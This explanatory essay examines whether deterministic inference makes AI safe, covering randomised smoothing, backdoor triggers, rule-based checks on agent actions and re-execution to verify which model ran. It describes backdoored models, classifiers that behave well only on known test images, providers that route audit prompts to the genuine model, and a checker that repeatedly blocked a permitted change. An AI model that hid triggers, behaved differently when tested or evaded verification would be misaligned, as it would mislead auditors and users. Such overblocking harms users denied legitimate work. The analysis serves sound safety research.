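Customers might find the coin toss for small refunds unfair, but the system that uses it always meets the safety requirement. The system that approves everything would give the same results on every re-run.

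Removing randomness from a safe system keeps it safe in this sense, because it only removes traces. If every possible reply is acceptable, any fixed choice among them is acceptable. However, removing randomness can break some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs either 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A deterministic version that always outputs the secret bit breaks this policy. The policy is weak, because if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two-thirds of the time, and anyone who can repeat the query will soon learn the secret.

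Determinism can also be a security requirement. If the answer a user receives never depends on other users' requests, it can't reveal anything about those requests. Qin and colleagues' definition guarantees this independence for logits and tokens, but not for response times.

### Deterministic but wrong

Qin and colleagues say that their definition does not require correct output, and their example of an engine that returns only zeros satisfies it. The proofs for Vosti don't establish correctness either. The engine proof treats each GPU operation as an unspecified function, and the kernel proof shows only that the batch doesn't affect the result. Both proofs would still hold if matrix multiplication always left out the last term of each sum.

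Even a server that computes every logit correctly can run an unsafe model. Suppose the company trained the refund assistant on old support conversations in which staff often approved refunds against company policy. The assistant would then tend to approve such refunds too, even on a correct, deterministic server.

### Untested inputs

Nobody can test a language model on every input, as one can with the simple refund rule. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 20-token prompts is

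$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}.$$

At a billion tests per second, running them all would take about $3 \times 10^{77}$ years. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{60}$ made sense, about $10^{34}$ would remain. Real prompts are also often much longer than 20 tokens.

Testers can take a random sample instead, which lets them estimate an upper limit on how often the model is likely to fail on similar prompts. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how an attacker can usually change a picture so slightly that it looks the same to people but an image classifier mislabels it. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Determinism helps the attacker a little, because an input that works once will work every time. Randomness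 alone is a poor defence, though, because the attacker can try again.

Someone who trains or modifies a model can also plant a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. For example, the refund assistant might follow company policy unless the customer's message contains a certain sequence of four tokens, and then approve everything. There are $6.25 \times 10^{18}$ such sequences. A million random 20-token prompts contain about 17 million of them, so the chance that the prompts include the trigger is about 1 in 370 billion. The assistant can be fully deterministic and still have this backdoor, and repeating the same million tests would not help find it.

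To draw conclusions about untested inputs, testers need a limit on how quickly the model's output can change as the input changes. Finkbeiner (2025) notes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that robustness, like determinism, concerns the relationship between several runs. The runs being compared have slightly different inputs for robustness and identical inputs for determinism.

A Lipschitz constant $K$ gives such a limit. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, the outputs differ by at most $Kd$. Suppose a classifier computes a number $f(x)$ and approves a request if the number is positive. Then no change to the input smaller than

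$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

can alter the decision. With $f(x) = 0.8$ and $K = 1$, this safe distance is 0.8. One calculation therefore covers every input within that distance, including all the ones nobody has tested.

Keeping $K$ small is difficult. The usual bound for a network multiplies the constants of its layers, so ten layers that can each double a difference give $K = 1{,}024$, and the safe distance shrinks to less than 0.001. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built *LipNeXt*, a set of image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, from layers that never increase a difference. Most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. For changes up to distance 1, LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% in the share of photographs from the large ImageNet collection that a classifier gets right and provably keeps right. This doesn't carry over directly to language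 models, because LipNeXt avoids attention, which has no straightforward bound on $K$.

Hu and colleagues call their guarantees deterministic, meaning that they hold with certainty rather than with high probability. This is a much stronger guarantee than repeatable outputs, and a buyer who sees "deterministic guarantee" should ask which one the developer means.

### A guarantee that relies on randomness

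Randomised smoothing produces a similar guarantee by adding random noise. The program makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and labels each copy with an ordinary classifier. It returns the most common label. Small changes to the image affect this label less because the noise is much larger.

Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change this method can withstand. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p > 1/2$. Then the smoothed answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

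$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.326, so the radius is about 1.16. For comparison, a change of size 1 could turn a single pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 255.

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the observed $p$. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$ in the worst direction, this classifier still gives the original label to a share of the noisy copies equal to

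$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of 0.8 lowers the share from 99% to about 77%, so the original label still wins. At a move of 1.16, the share falls to 50% and the guarantee no longer holds. The formula holds whether the underlying classifier is deterministic or random, so the guarantee does not depend on determinism.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the radius would be too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Fewer copies give a weaker guarantee. With 100 copies, the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ would be only about 0.75, even if every copy got the same label.

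*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes randomised smoothing as turning probabilities into a deterministic guarantee, whereas Hu and colleagues call its guarantees probabilistic. The radius is certain if $p$ is known exactly, but estimating $p$ leaves a small chance of error.

That chance also holds only if the attacker can't predict the noise. If a developer always used the same seed to make predictions repeatable, an attacker who learned the seed could search for an image that the model gets wrong with that exact noise. The developer can avoid this by using a new seed for each prediction and recording it afterwards, so that an auditor can still repeat the prediction.

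Another assumption is that the classifier treats each copy independently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that answers 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. Any certificate issued during the first million calls would be false, because the classifier would later answer 1 for every input.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the label is right. With $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was correct on 67% of images, and correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3, their best result was 12%. The radius measures changes to pixels, so the guarantee doesn't transfer easily to prompts, where a harmful rewording may replace most of the tokens.

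Later papers describe further limits of randomized smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply if developers don't train the classifier on noisy images. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only the smoothed system, so it doesn't help someone who needs the original system's exact predictions, for example in a physics simulation.

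*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the guarantee with actual attacks on a smoothed detector that uses a language model to find suspicious network traffic. In every test, the detector withstood more attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the attack figure includes only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figure also includes inputs it misclassified without an attack and counts them as failures. A stronger attack might also have succeeded more often.

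### When rounding breaks the guarantee

The proof for randomised smoothing assumes exact arithmetic. Voráček and Hein show that it can fail on a real computer, using a classifier that subtracts $a = 210/255$ from the input $x$, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals $x$. In exact arithmetic, the classifier would always return 1.

On the three-digit machine from earlier, rounding errors reveal whether noise was added to $a$, which is 0.824, or to 0. Adding noise of 0.00456 to $a$ gives 0.829 after rounding. The classifier subtracts 0.824, gets 0.005, adds 0.824 and gets 0.829 again, so it returns 1. Adding the same noise to 0 gives 0.00456. The classifier subtracts 0.824, gets −0.819, adds 0.824 and gets 0.005, which is not 0.00456, so it returns 0.

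In a test with ordinary 64-bit numbers and $\sigma = 0.5$, all 100,000 noisy copies of the input 210/255 got the label 1, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. The input 0 is within that radius, about 0.82 away, but only 46% of its noisy copies got the label 1, so its smoothed label was 0. Fixing the seed would make this false certificate repeatable.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Their classifier received a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They also outlined how a company could use this classifier near the known test images and an ordinary network everywhere else. They compared this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers programmed engines to detect emissions tests. The test images would act as a hidden trigger for good behaviour,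 and the system could still be deterministic.

Voráček and Hein fix this with a version of smoothing that accounts for rounding and adds almost no computation for images. On ordinary classifiers it produced nearly the same certificates as the original version, so serious errors may be rare when nobody is trying to cause them. But in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found attacks that use rounding errors to defeat other certificates, including exact ones for simple linear classifiers. They recommend calculating with intervals wide enough to contain every possible rounding error.

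### What safety engineers require

Aviation and automotive engineers have long had to show that software is safe. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, compares newer methods for AI with DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, and ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. According to Zhao, both are meant to produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

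In Zhao's simplified comparison, traditional safety engineering models a system as $y = S(x)$, with one output for each input, while an AI system has a probability $P(y \mid x)$ for each output. The traditional approach therefore assumes determinism, but engineers who can make that assumption still need evidence that the outputs are acceptable.

Reproducibility makes some of that evidence easier to check. Zhao proposes attaching a record to each safety claim, with the measured result, a fingerprint of the model, the test logs and details such as the dataset and software version, so that anyone who doubts the claim can try to repeat the test. In Zhao's example, the recorded accuracy under a particular attack is 0.85. A perfect repetition would confirm that figure but would not show whether it is high enough.

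Aviation regulators are still developing their rules for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), summarised its approach for a conference in September 2026. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI dates from March 2024. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 for comment on 3 June 2026, adding guidance on further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow.

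EASA's summary does not list determinism among the evidence it expects. The nearest item is configuration control, which means tracking which version is in use. Developers also have to define requirements, test robustness, show that their training data are representative, and link the results to the aircraft's overall safety assessment. Tests should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and monitoring has to continue after the system enters service. EASA adds that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person has a workable role.

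The developer must also declare an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this definition as central to EASA's approach. Limiting the conditions makes the problem of untested inputs more manageable. A system that recognises runways in daylight has to handle a far smaller range of inputs than a chatbot that accepts any text, although there are still too many possible images to test each one.

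An earlier NASA presentation on EASA's first guidelines lists unpredictability as one challenge, and the lack of any guarantee of robustness or of the absence of "unintended function" as another. A hidden trigger would be an unintended function. Determinism doesn't solve the predictability problem either, because the presentation attributes it partly to the complexity of the models. A deterministic network gives the same output each time an input is repeated, but engineers may be unable to predict its output for a new input without running it.

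EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output for safety without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. By this standard, an automated evaluation that determines whether a system may operate would need evidence that its verdicts are correct, and getting the same verdicts on a second run would not provide that evidence.

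## Do deterministic checks on an agent's state make its actions safe?

Some developers leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to check each action the agent proposes against a fixed rule or formula before the action takes effect. This check can reliably stop the actions the rule forbids. Whether the actions it allows are safe depends on whether the rule covers the hazard and whether the program's information about the state is accurate, complete and current.

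### From proposed action to recorded verdict

Suppose the refund assistant proposes a refund of 30 dollars on an order. The checking program takes a snapshot of the state, here the order's date and today's date. It applies the company's limits on the amount and the order's age, and approves or rejects the refund. Before anything else happens, it records the proposed action, the snapshot, the version of the rule and the verdict. If the program approved the refund, the payment system pays it. If not, the assistant gets a message with the reason and can try something else.

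In symbols, the verdict is

$$v = g_k(a, s),$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ the snapshot and $g_k$ version $k$ of the rule. If the rule uses nothing else, anyone who has $a$, $s$ and $k$ can recompute $v$. This is what determinism guarantees here, and it is useful. An auditor can see which rule produced a verdict, and a team that corrects a rule can run it on stored snapshots to see which past verdicts would change.

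AgenticRail's *Deterministic AI Enforcement*, a page from a vendor of deterministic checks, contrasts them with a filter that uses a model. In its example, the filter scores a credit decision at 0.73 on Tuesday and 0.68 on Wednesday, with a threshold of 0.70, so the company allows the decision one day and blocks it the next. A fixed rule avoids this inconsistency. But *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), a draft standard for auditing how organisations govern AI, states that its determinism applies to the verification, not to the AI systems, and that it does not address whether those systems are correct or safe.

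### The claim for KAIROS

AnankeLabs makes a stronger claim for KAIROS, its pre-release product for checking agents' actions. KAIROS describes each agent by two numbers: lambda (Λ), the rate at which the agent pursues its objectives, and gamma (Γ), its margin against hazardous states. It rejects an action if, for example, Γ is below a set floor, a preview of the action looks unsafe, or the snapshot is too old. The company says identical inputs always produce identical outputs, and this makes correctness "strictly verifiable". It also reports that KAIROS passes all 52 scenarios in an automated test that compares the decision, the reason and three other details with the expected results.

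These tests help catch regressions, and they show that KAIROS returns the verdicts its developers expected in 52 situations. They can't show that those verdicts are right or that KAIROS handles other situations well, although AnankeLabs calls the result a proof of correctness.

Much depends on what Γ measures. According to AnankeLabs' *Calibrating the AI Safety Adapter*, it is the lowest of six scores:

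- the distance from a capability limit
- the agent's remaining permissions
- the availability of human reviewers
- the completeness of the audit log
- the number of tool calls left
- the confidence that a separate safety classifier reports in itself

If five of these scores are 0.9 and the availability of reviewers is 0.1, then Γ is 0.1, and the action fails because Γ is below the default floor of 0.20. The scores describe the controls around the agent, which matter for safety. But an agent about to pay the wrong supplier could still have a high Γ if its logs are complete, its reviewers are available and its classifier is confident.

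AnankeLabs also lets the operator choose the floor. Of 57,600 simulated actions that the company counted as harmless, KAIROS flagged 3.55% with a floor of 0.20 and 0.02% with a floor of 0.05. AnankeLabs discloses that all of its data is synthetic and that it rated none of the 144 settings behind the data as strongly supported by public sources.

A further formula combines the two numbers. AnankeLabs' *Substrate* defines a stability index, in its simplest form

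$$S = \frac{\Gamma}{\Lambda},$$

and describes collapse as certain when $S < 1$. A sample response in AnankeLabs' *Architecture* has Γ at 0.68 and Λ at 0.89, which would make $S$ about 0.76. The response nevertheless lists a stability of 2.40 and passes the request. The numbers may only be illustrative, or the software may calculate stability in another way. In any case, to show that agents fail below 1, the company would have to compare the index with what real agents went on to do.

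AnankeLabs has also tested KAIROS with a live language model. The model attempted each of six tasks in a sandbox 20 times, ten with KAIROS able to intervene and ten with KAIROS only monitoring. KAIROS rejected all 48 risky tool calls and all 20 states with a low alignment score. However, the experimenters had labelled the risky tools in advance and set the alignment scores themselves, at 10 for two tasks and 22 for the rest. The results show that KAIROS applied its settings correctly, but not that it can measure an agent's alignment or detect a danger that nobody has labelled.

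No independent test of KAIROS appears to be public. In the terms of use on its *Field Notes*, AnankeLabs advises against relying solely on its simulation outputs for safety-critical decisions.

### Two payments and one snapshot

A verdict can be correct for its snapshot and still lead to a bad result. Suppose a company allows its purchasing agent to spend at most \$1,000 a day, and the snapshot shows that the agent has spent \$400. The agent proposes two payments of \$500 at nearly the same time, and the program checks both against this snapshot. Each check computes

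$$400 + 500 = 900 \le 1{,}000,$$

so both payments pass. The agent has now spent \$1,400. An auditor who replays the two verdicts will find that both match the record perfectly.

The snapshot was accurate when the program took it, but the first payment made it out of date. Rejecting old snapshots would not help much, because the payments may be only a second apart. The program has to read the total again at the moment of payment and finish one payment before it checks the next. The second check then computes $900 + 500 = 1{,}400$ and rejects the payment.

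*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to deal with changes like this. A version check rejects an action if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. A predicate check looks again at the facts the rule depends on. After the first \$500 payment, a version check would reject a second payment of \$50 because the total is different. A predicate check would allow it because \$950 is within the limit. The version check is therefore safe here but blocks legitimate work.

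### Untrue or incomplete state

The snapshot may be wrong from the start. To reduce this risk, KAIROS takes its measurements from independent monitoring tools rather than from the model's own reports, according to AnankeLabs' *Physics of Containment*. It can also check a digital signature on each snapshot. A signature helps show where the numbers came from and that nobody altered them on the way, but the monitoring tool may still have measured the wrong thing. AnankeLabs' *LLM Adapter (AI Safety)* gives an example. When an application hands a task from one model to another, the snapshot has to describe the new model. If it still describes the old one, KAIROS evaluates the action against the wrong profile without warning.

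Missing information can also make a check block legitimate actions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that tried to make a permitted change to an order. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950. The checker rejected the change five times because it could not confirm the status, and the episode ended without the change. This checker was a language model, but a fixed rule with the same input would also have lacked the status.

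Some deterministic checks rely on another model for part of their input. For example, a rule might require that a customer has proved their identity, with a language model reading the conversation and filling in "yes" or "no". The rule accepts a "yes" even when the model misread the conversation. If the record stores only the "yes", a replay reruns the rule but not the model's reading of the conversation, which is the step more likely to be wrong. In KAIROS, the safety classifier's confidence is an input of this kind.

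### Rules that leave out a case

A rule can also receive perfect information and not use the relevant part. AgenticRail's product enforces the order of steps, so an agent handling a credit application cannot approve it before the fraud check is complete. This is a sensible safeguard, but the check may have found fraud, and the approval will still pass unless another rule tests the result.

Many harmful outcomes result from several actions together. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that typical rules inspect only the pending action and perhaps one flag from earlier in the session. Cedar, a language for writing access rules, keeps no memory of earlier requests by design, though programmers often combine it with a separate store of data. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes this lack of memory as a limitation for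 agents, whose permissions may depend on what they did before. Enforcing the \$1,000 limit, for example, requires information about earlier payments, since no single payment shows whether the agent has reached it.

Omissions become more likely when a model writes the rules. In a test from *AgentSpec* (2025), a system for enforcing rules on agents, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that were right about 96% of the time when they flagged something (95.56% precision) but missed about 29% of what they should have flagged (70.96% recall).

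### How much do rule-based checks help?

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested fixed rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agent must follow a written policy, but the database tools also carry out changes that the policy forbids. Four rules checked each proposed change against the current database and blocked any that broke the policy.

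The agent used GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, and attempted 50 tasks five times each. It completed 74 of 250 attempts correctly (29.6%) without the rules and 105 (42.0%) with them. A second experiment with 750 attempts per condition gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking a forbidden change can help the agent succeed, because the change would have left the database in the wrong state.

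The rules differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as false if the benchmark's correct solution included the blocked change.

| Rule | Blocks | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Respect the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Don't change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

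All four rules are deterministic, but the baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation rule with almost all of the improvement, but their evidence is mixed. Removing that rule from a set of five lowered the success rate only slightly, and removing any of the others raised it.

The cancellation rule worked especially well on a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The rule is based on the database, not on what the customer says. Agents with the rules solved this task in all 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16.

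The rules also hurt performance on some tasks. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but on three tasks the rules fired and the agent did worse than before. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already block most forbidden changes, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with a different set of rules. This drop could be chance, although Reddy and colleagues found a bug that blocked corrected requests.

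Even in the main experiment, the agent with the rules failed in 58% of attempts. A block prevents one bad change, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. On one task, the same rule blocked it repeatedly and it failed all five times. The rules were also written for the same 50 tasks they were tested on, so the benefit may be smaller on new tasks.

Language-model checkers have done worse in some tests on similar tasks. In 2,160 episodes with two agents, Im found no significant reduction in forbidden changes when a model checked each change first. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used two small open models on an earlier version of the benchmark. Their checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. These results can't show how much better a fixed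 rule would have done, because the agents, tasks and definitions of a violation differ between the studies.

Im also graded finished episodes with a simple deterministic check, which compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Among 120 episodes that people had labelled, the check caught all 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, while a model judge that repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time caught none. But people found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about a change was wrong, and the check caught only 24 of them. In most of the episodes it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

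### What a proof about the rule adds

Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof can cover every sequence of actions, however long. For the spending limit, let $T_n$ be the day's total after $n$ payments, starting from $T_0 = 0$. The rule allows a payment $a$ only if $T_n + a \le 1{,}000$, and the new total is then

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + a \le 1{,}000.$$

If the total is within the limit before a payment, it is also within the limit afterwards, so it can never exceed \$1,000.

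*Tether* (2026) applies this method to larger sets of rules. A language model tries to write the proof, and Lean, a program for checking proofs, verifies it, so users don't have to trust the language model's reasoning. If the rules don't guarantee the property, the method can produce a sequence of actions that breaks it, which shows the developer what to fix. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves theorems about the same code that checks the agent's actions, rather than about a separate description of the rules that could differ from the code by mistake.

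These proofs still depend on correct inputs. The proof for the spending limit assumes that $T_n$ is the real total at the moment of payment. In the example with two payments, the second check used \$400 when the real total was already \$900, so the agent exceeded the limit even though the proof contains no error. LEANGUARD similarly relies on trusted evidence, which consists of a database snapshot and a journal of earlier events. *FAVA* (2026), which checks permissions with an automatic solver, limits its guarantee to the formal model of the agent's task and does not guarantee that the program extracted everything relevant from the original text.

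A proof also needs a precise statement of what the rules should achieve, and this statement may not match what the company wants. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that writes access rules in Cedar and checks them against a formal target. When the system was given the target for each of 221 tasks, it found rules that met all the targets. In a separate test on 200 cases with known correct rules, its rules were equivalent to the correct ones in 89%, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the rules directly. Because its rules differed from the correct ones in the other 11%, people who know the purpose of a policy need to review the formal target as well as the proof.

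## Can re-running a computation show which model produced an output?

A checker with a model's weights can re-run a recorded request and compare the result with the output the provider delivered. If the two match, the output is consistent with that model. But a match can't show that the provider recorded the request honestly, or that it used the same model for other requests.

Customers can't see what runs behind a commercial AI service. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could cut corners to save money, including switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights in fewer bits, shortening the model's reasoning or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

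Safety auditors have the same problem. Suppose an auditor tests the refund assistant and finds that it follows company policy. If the company then runs a different version, the result may no longer apply. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful.

### The commitment and the run record

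Re-execution starts with a commitment, a short published value that binds the provider to specific data. The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash of the weights file. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so a provider that later gives the checker different weights will be caught. The provider can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

The provider then records each run. The checker needs everything that could change the output, so a commitment to the weights alone is not enough.

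| What to record | Why the checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights and number formats | A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model performs a different computation |
| Tokenizer | It determines which tokens the model receives for a given text |
| Prompt template and hidden instructions | The provider adds these to the user's message, usually without showing them |
| Conversation so far and retrieved documents | They are part of the prompt |
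| Sampling rule, its settings and the sampler's state | They determine which token the program picks from the logits |
| Software versions and type of hardware | They can change the order of addition and the rounding |
| Every tool result, for an agent | The program writes it into the next prompt |

Providers may also restrict which tokens the model can choose, for example to keep its output in a valid data format, and may stop the answer at certain words. Song includes both kinds of rule in the commitment.

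### What a match shows

Let $W$ be the committed configuration, $x$ the recorded input and $R$ the recorded state of the sampler. The checker computes

$$\hat{y} = \text{Run}(W, x, R)$$

and compares $\hat{y}$ with the delivered output $y$. If they are equal, $y$ is what the committed model produces from the recorded input.

A different model could have produced the same output. If the refund assistant only ever answers "approved" or "refused", a much smaller model will often give the same answer, and comparing the answers then can't reveal that the models were swapped. Long answers are better evidence because two different models rarely produce the same hundreds of tokens. Logits are better still because different weights will almost never produce exactly the same logits.

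The provider may also have tried several seeds and kept the output it wanted. At a temperature of 1, the refund assistant refuses a request 1.9% of the time. A company that wants to turn down a particular customer could keep trying seeds until it gets a refusal, which would take about 53 tries on average. If it records only the last seed, the re-run will still match. Customers can prevent this by choosing the seed themselves.

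A re-run also doesn't check whether the recorded input is accurate. Suppose the order database shows that a parcel arrived, but the company's record lists it as lost. The checker will feed the false entry to the model and reproduce the refund. Customers can check their own messages in the record, but they usually can't check what a database or website returned.

A match also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether the weights contain a hidden trigger. Hatta points out that outsiders can't tell whether published weights came from the training procedure the developer described.

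A match covers only the request that was re-run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their answers, considers providers that recognise published audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can counter this by re-running a random sample of ordinary requests. If a provider substitutes another model on 5% of requests, and a re-run always detects it, 60 random checks have a $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$ chance of finding at least one case. But they would almost certainly miss a single substitution among a million requests.

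### What hashes and signatures show

A hash shows whether a record has changed. If the provider publishes a record's hash and later edits the record, the edited record will no longer match the published hash. A digital signature also shows who issued the record, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature.

Neither the hash nor the signature shows that the record was true on Monday. A provider can run a small model, write the name of a large one in the record, and still produce a valid hash and signature. As Song notes, a signed receipt is a statement by the party the customer wants to check.

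Receipts are still useful because the provider can't deny them later. If a re-run contradicts a signed receipt, the customer has evidence to show others. Customers who keep their receipts can also check that their requests appear in the provider's log. Without this check, the provider could omit every request it served with the wrong model, and all the remaining records would pass.

### EigenAI: exact re-execution with penalties

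*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service of the same name that combines exact re-execution with financial penalties. Operators, who run the models, deposit money that they can lose if they cheat. Each request specifies the software, the type of GPU, the decoding rule and the seed. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the output, and publishes them with a signed receipt that contains a hash of each.

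Anyone can then challenge the result within a fixed period. After a challenge, a randomly chosen committee re-runs the request inside protected hardware, which keeps the customer's data private. Each member votes on whether the new output matches the original byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds vote yes, the operator loses money, some of which goes to the challenger and the committee.

This only works if inference is deterministic, because otherwise honest operators would lose money over rounding errors. Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, for 10,000 runs, and every result matched. If these runs are treated as random samples, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. During testing, faulty memory caused mismatches until the developers turned on error correction, so a hardware fault could make an honest operator look dishonest.

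Outputs from an A100 and an H100 never matched, so the committee has to use the same type of GPU as the operator. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, a company blog post, attributes the mismatch to physics and says engineering can't remove it. But Cooper and colleagues got identical bits from the linear layers on these two types of GPU by restricting the arithmetic, although this slows inference.

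Alves and colleagues report that determinism increases EigenAI's response time by only 1.8%, far less than in the tests of vLLM and SGLang. The figures aren't directly comparable because EigenAI is based on a different engine, llama.cpp, and its speed test used batches of only eight requests. The determinism tests varied the batch size by 20%, but the load on a busy server can change much more.

The paper also states that one honest checker is enough to detect fraud. This is true if that checker re-runs the fraudulent request in time, but if nobody does, the false output stands. Punishing the operator takes more than one honest checker. In a committee of nine, six dishonest members could approve a false output, and four could make an honest operator lose money by leaving the operator with only five supporting votes. Alves and colleagues therefore assume that honest members hold at least two-thirds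 of the deposited money. A randomly chosen committee could still contain a larger share of dishonest members.

The penalty is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. Let $G$ be the operator's gain from a false output, $S$ the penalty and $\pi$ the probability of a successful challenge. The expected gain is negative if

$$(1-\pi)G - \pi S < 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \pi > \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

An operator that saves \$100 by using a cheaper model and risks \$9,900 loses money on average if its chance of getting caught is above 1%. But EigenCloud also wants AI models to settle prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and mentions one market with over \$200 million in trades. If a false verdict were worth \$10 million to the operator and the penalty were \$1 million, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed about 91% for cheating to lose money on average.

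EigenCloud advertises the result as "cryptographic proof". Alves and colleagues more carefully call the guarantee "cryptoeconomical", meaning it depends partly on financial incentives. The blog post also suggests that re-running an AI judge would end disputes about whether the model was biased. A re-run could show that the operator used the agreed model, but not that the model was fair.

For agents, a request can include a hash of the tool results the model received. The hash ties the request to those results, but signed logs of calls to outside tools are still future work.

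### Two providers and a referee

A customer's ordinary computer may not be powerful enough to re-run a whole request. In refereed delegation, the customer gives the same task to two or more providers and investigates only if their answers differ. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to machine learning in *Verde*. The customer is certain to get the correct result if at least one provider is honest.

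Suppose a computation has 1,000 operations and two providers disagree about the result. Each sends the referee, who may be the customer, a list of hashes of its intermediate results. The lists first differ at the 412th hash, so both providers started operation 412 from the same numbers, and the referee only has to compute that operation to see who is wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

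*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the referee doesn't need the whole list and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. If each round halves the range, 1,000 operations take about ten rounds.

Honest providers must produce results that are identical to the last bit, or the referee would accuse one of them over a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote operations that add numbers in the same order on different types of GPU. In tests on two versions of the A100, these operations increased inference time by 58% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and by 98% for one with eight billion. Because two providers both run the model, the larger one takes about four times the original computation. The operations work only in 32-bit arithmetic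 and on a single GPU.

If all the providers are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, the customer accepts it. Providers can also give the same wrong answer without conspiring, for example if they rent machines in the same data centre and share a fault. Agreement between two companies is weaker evidence if they depend on the same supplier.

### Comparison within a tolerance

Many providers use different hardware or software from the checker, so their results won't match exactly even when they run the model they claim to. The checker can then accept small differences and look for ones too large to come from rounding.

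*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, since rounding affects large values least. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full activations for 32 tokens. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, which is much faster than generating the answer, and compares the same 128 values with the fingerprint.

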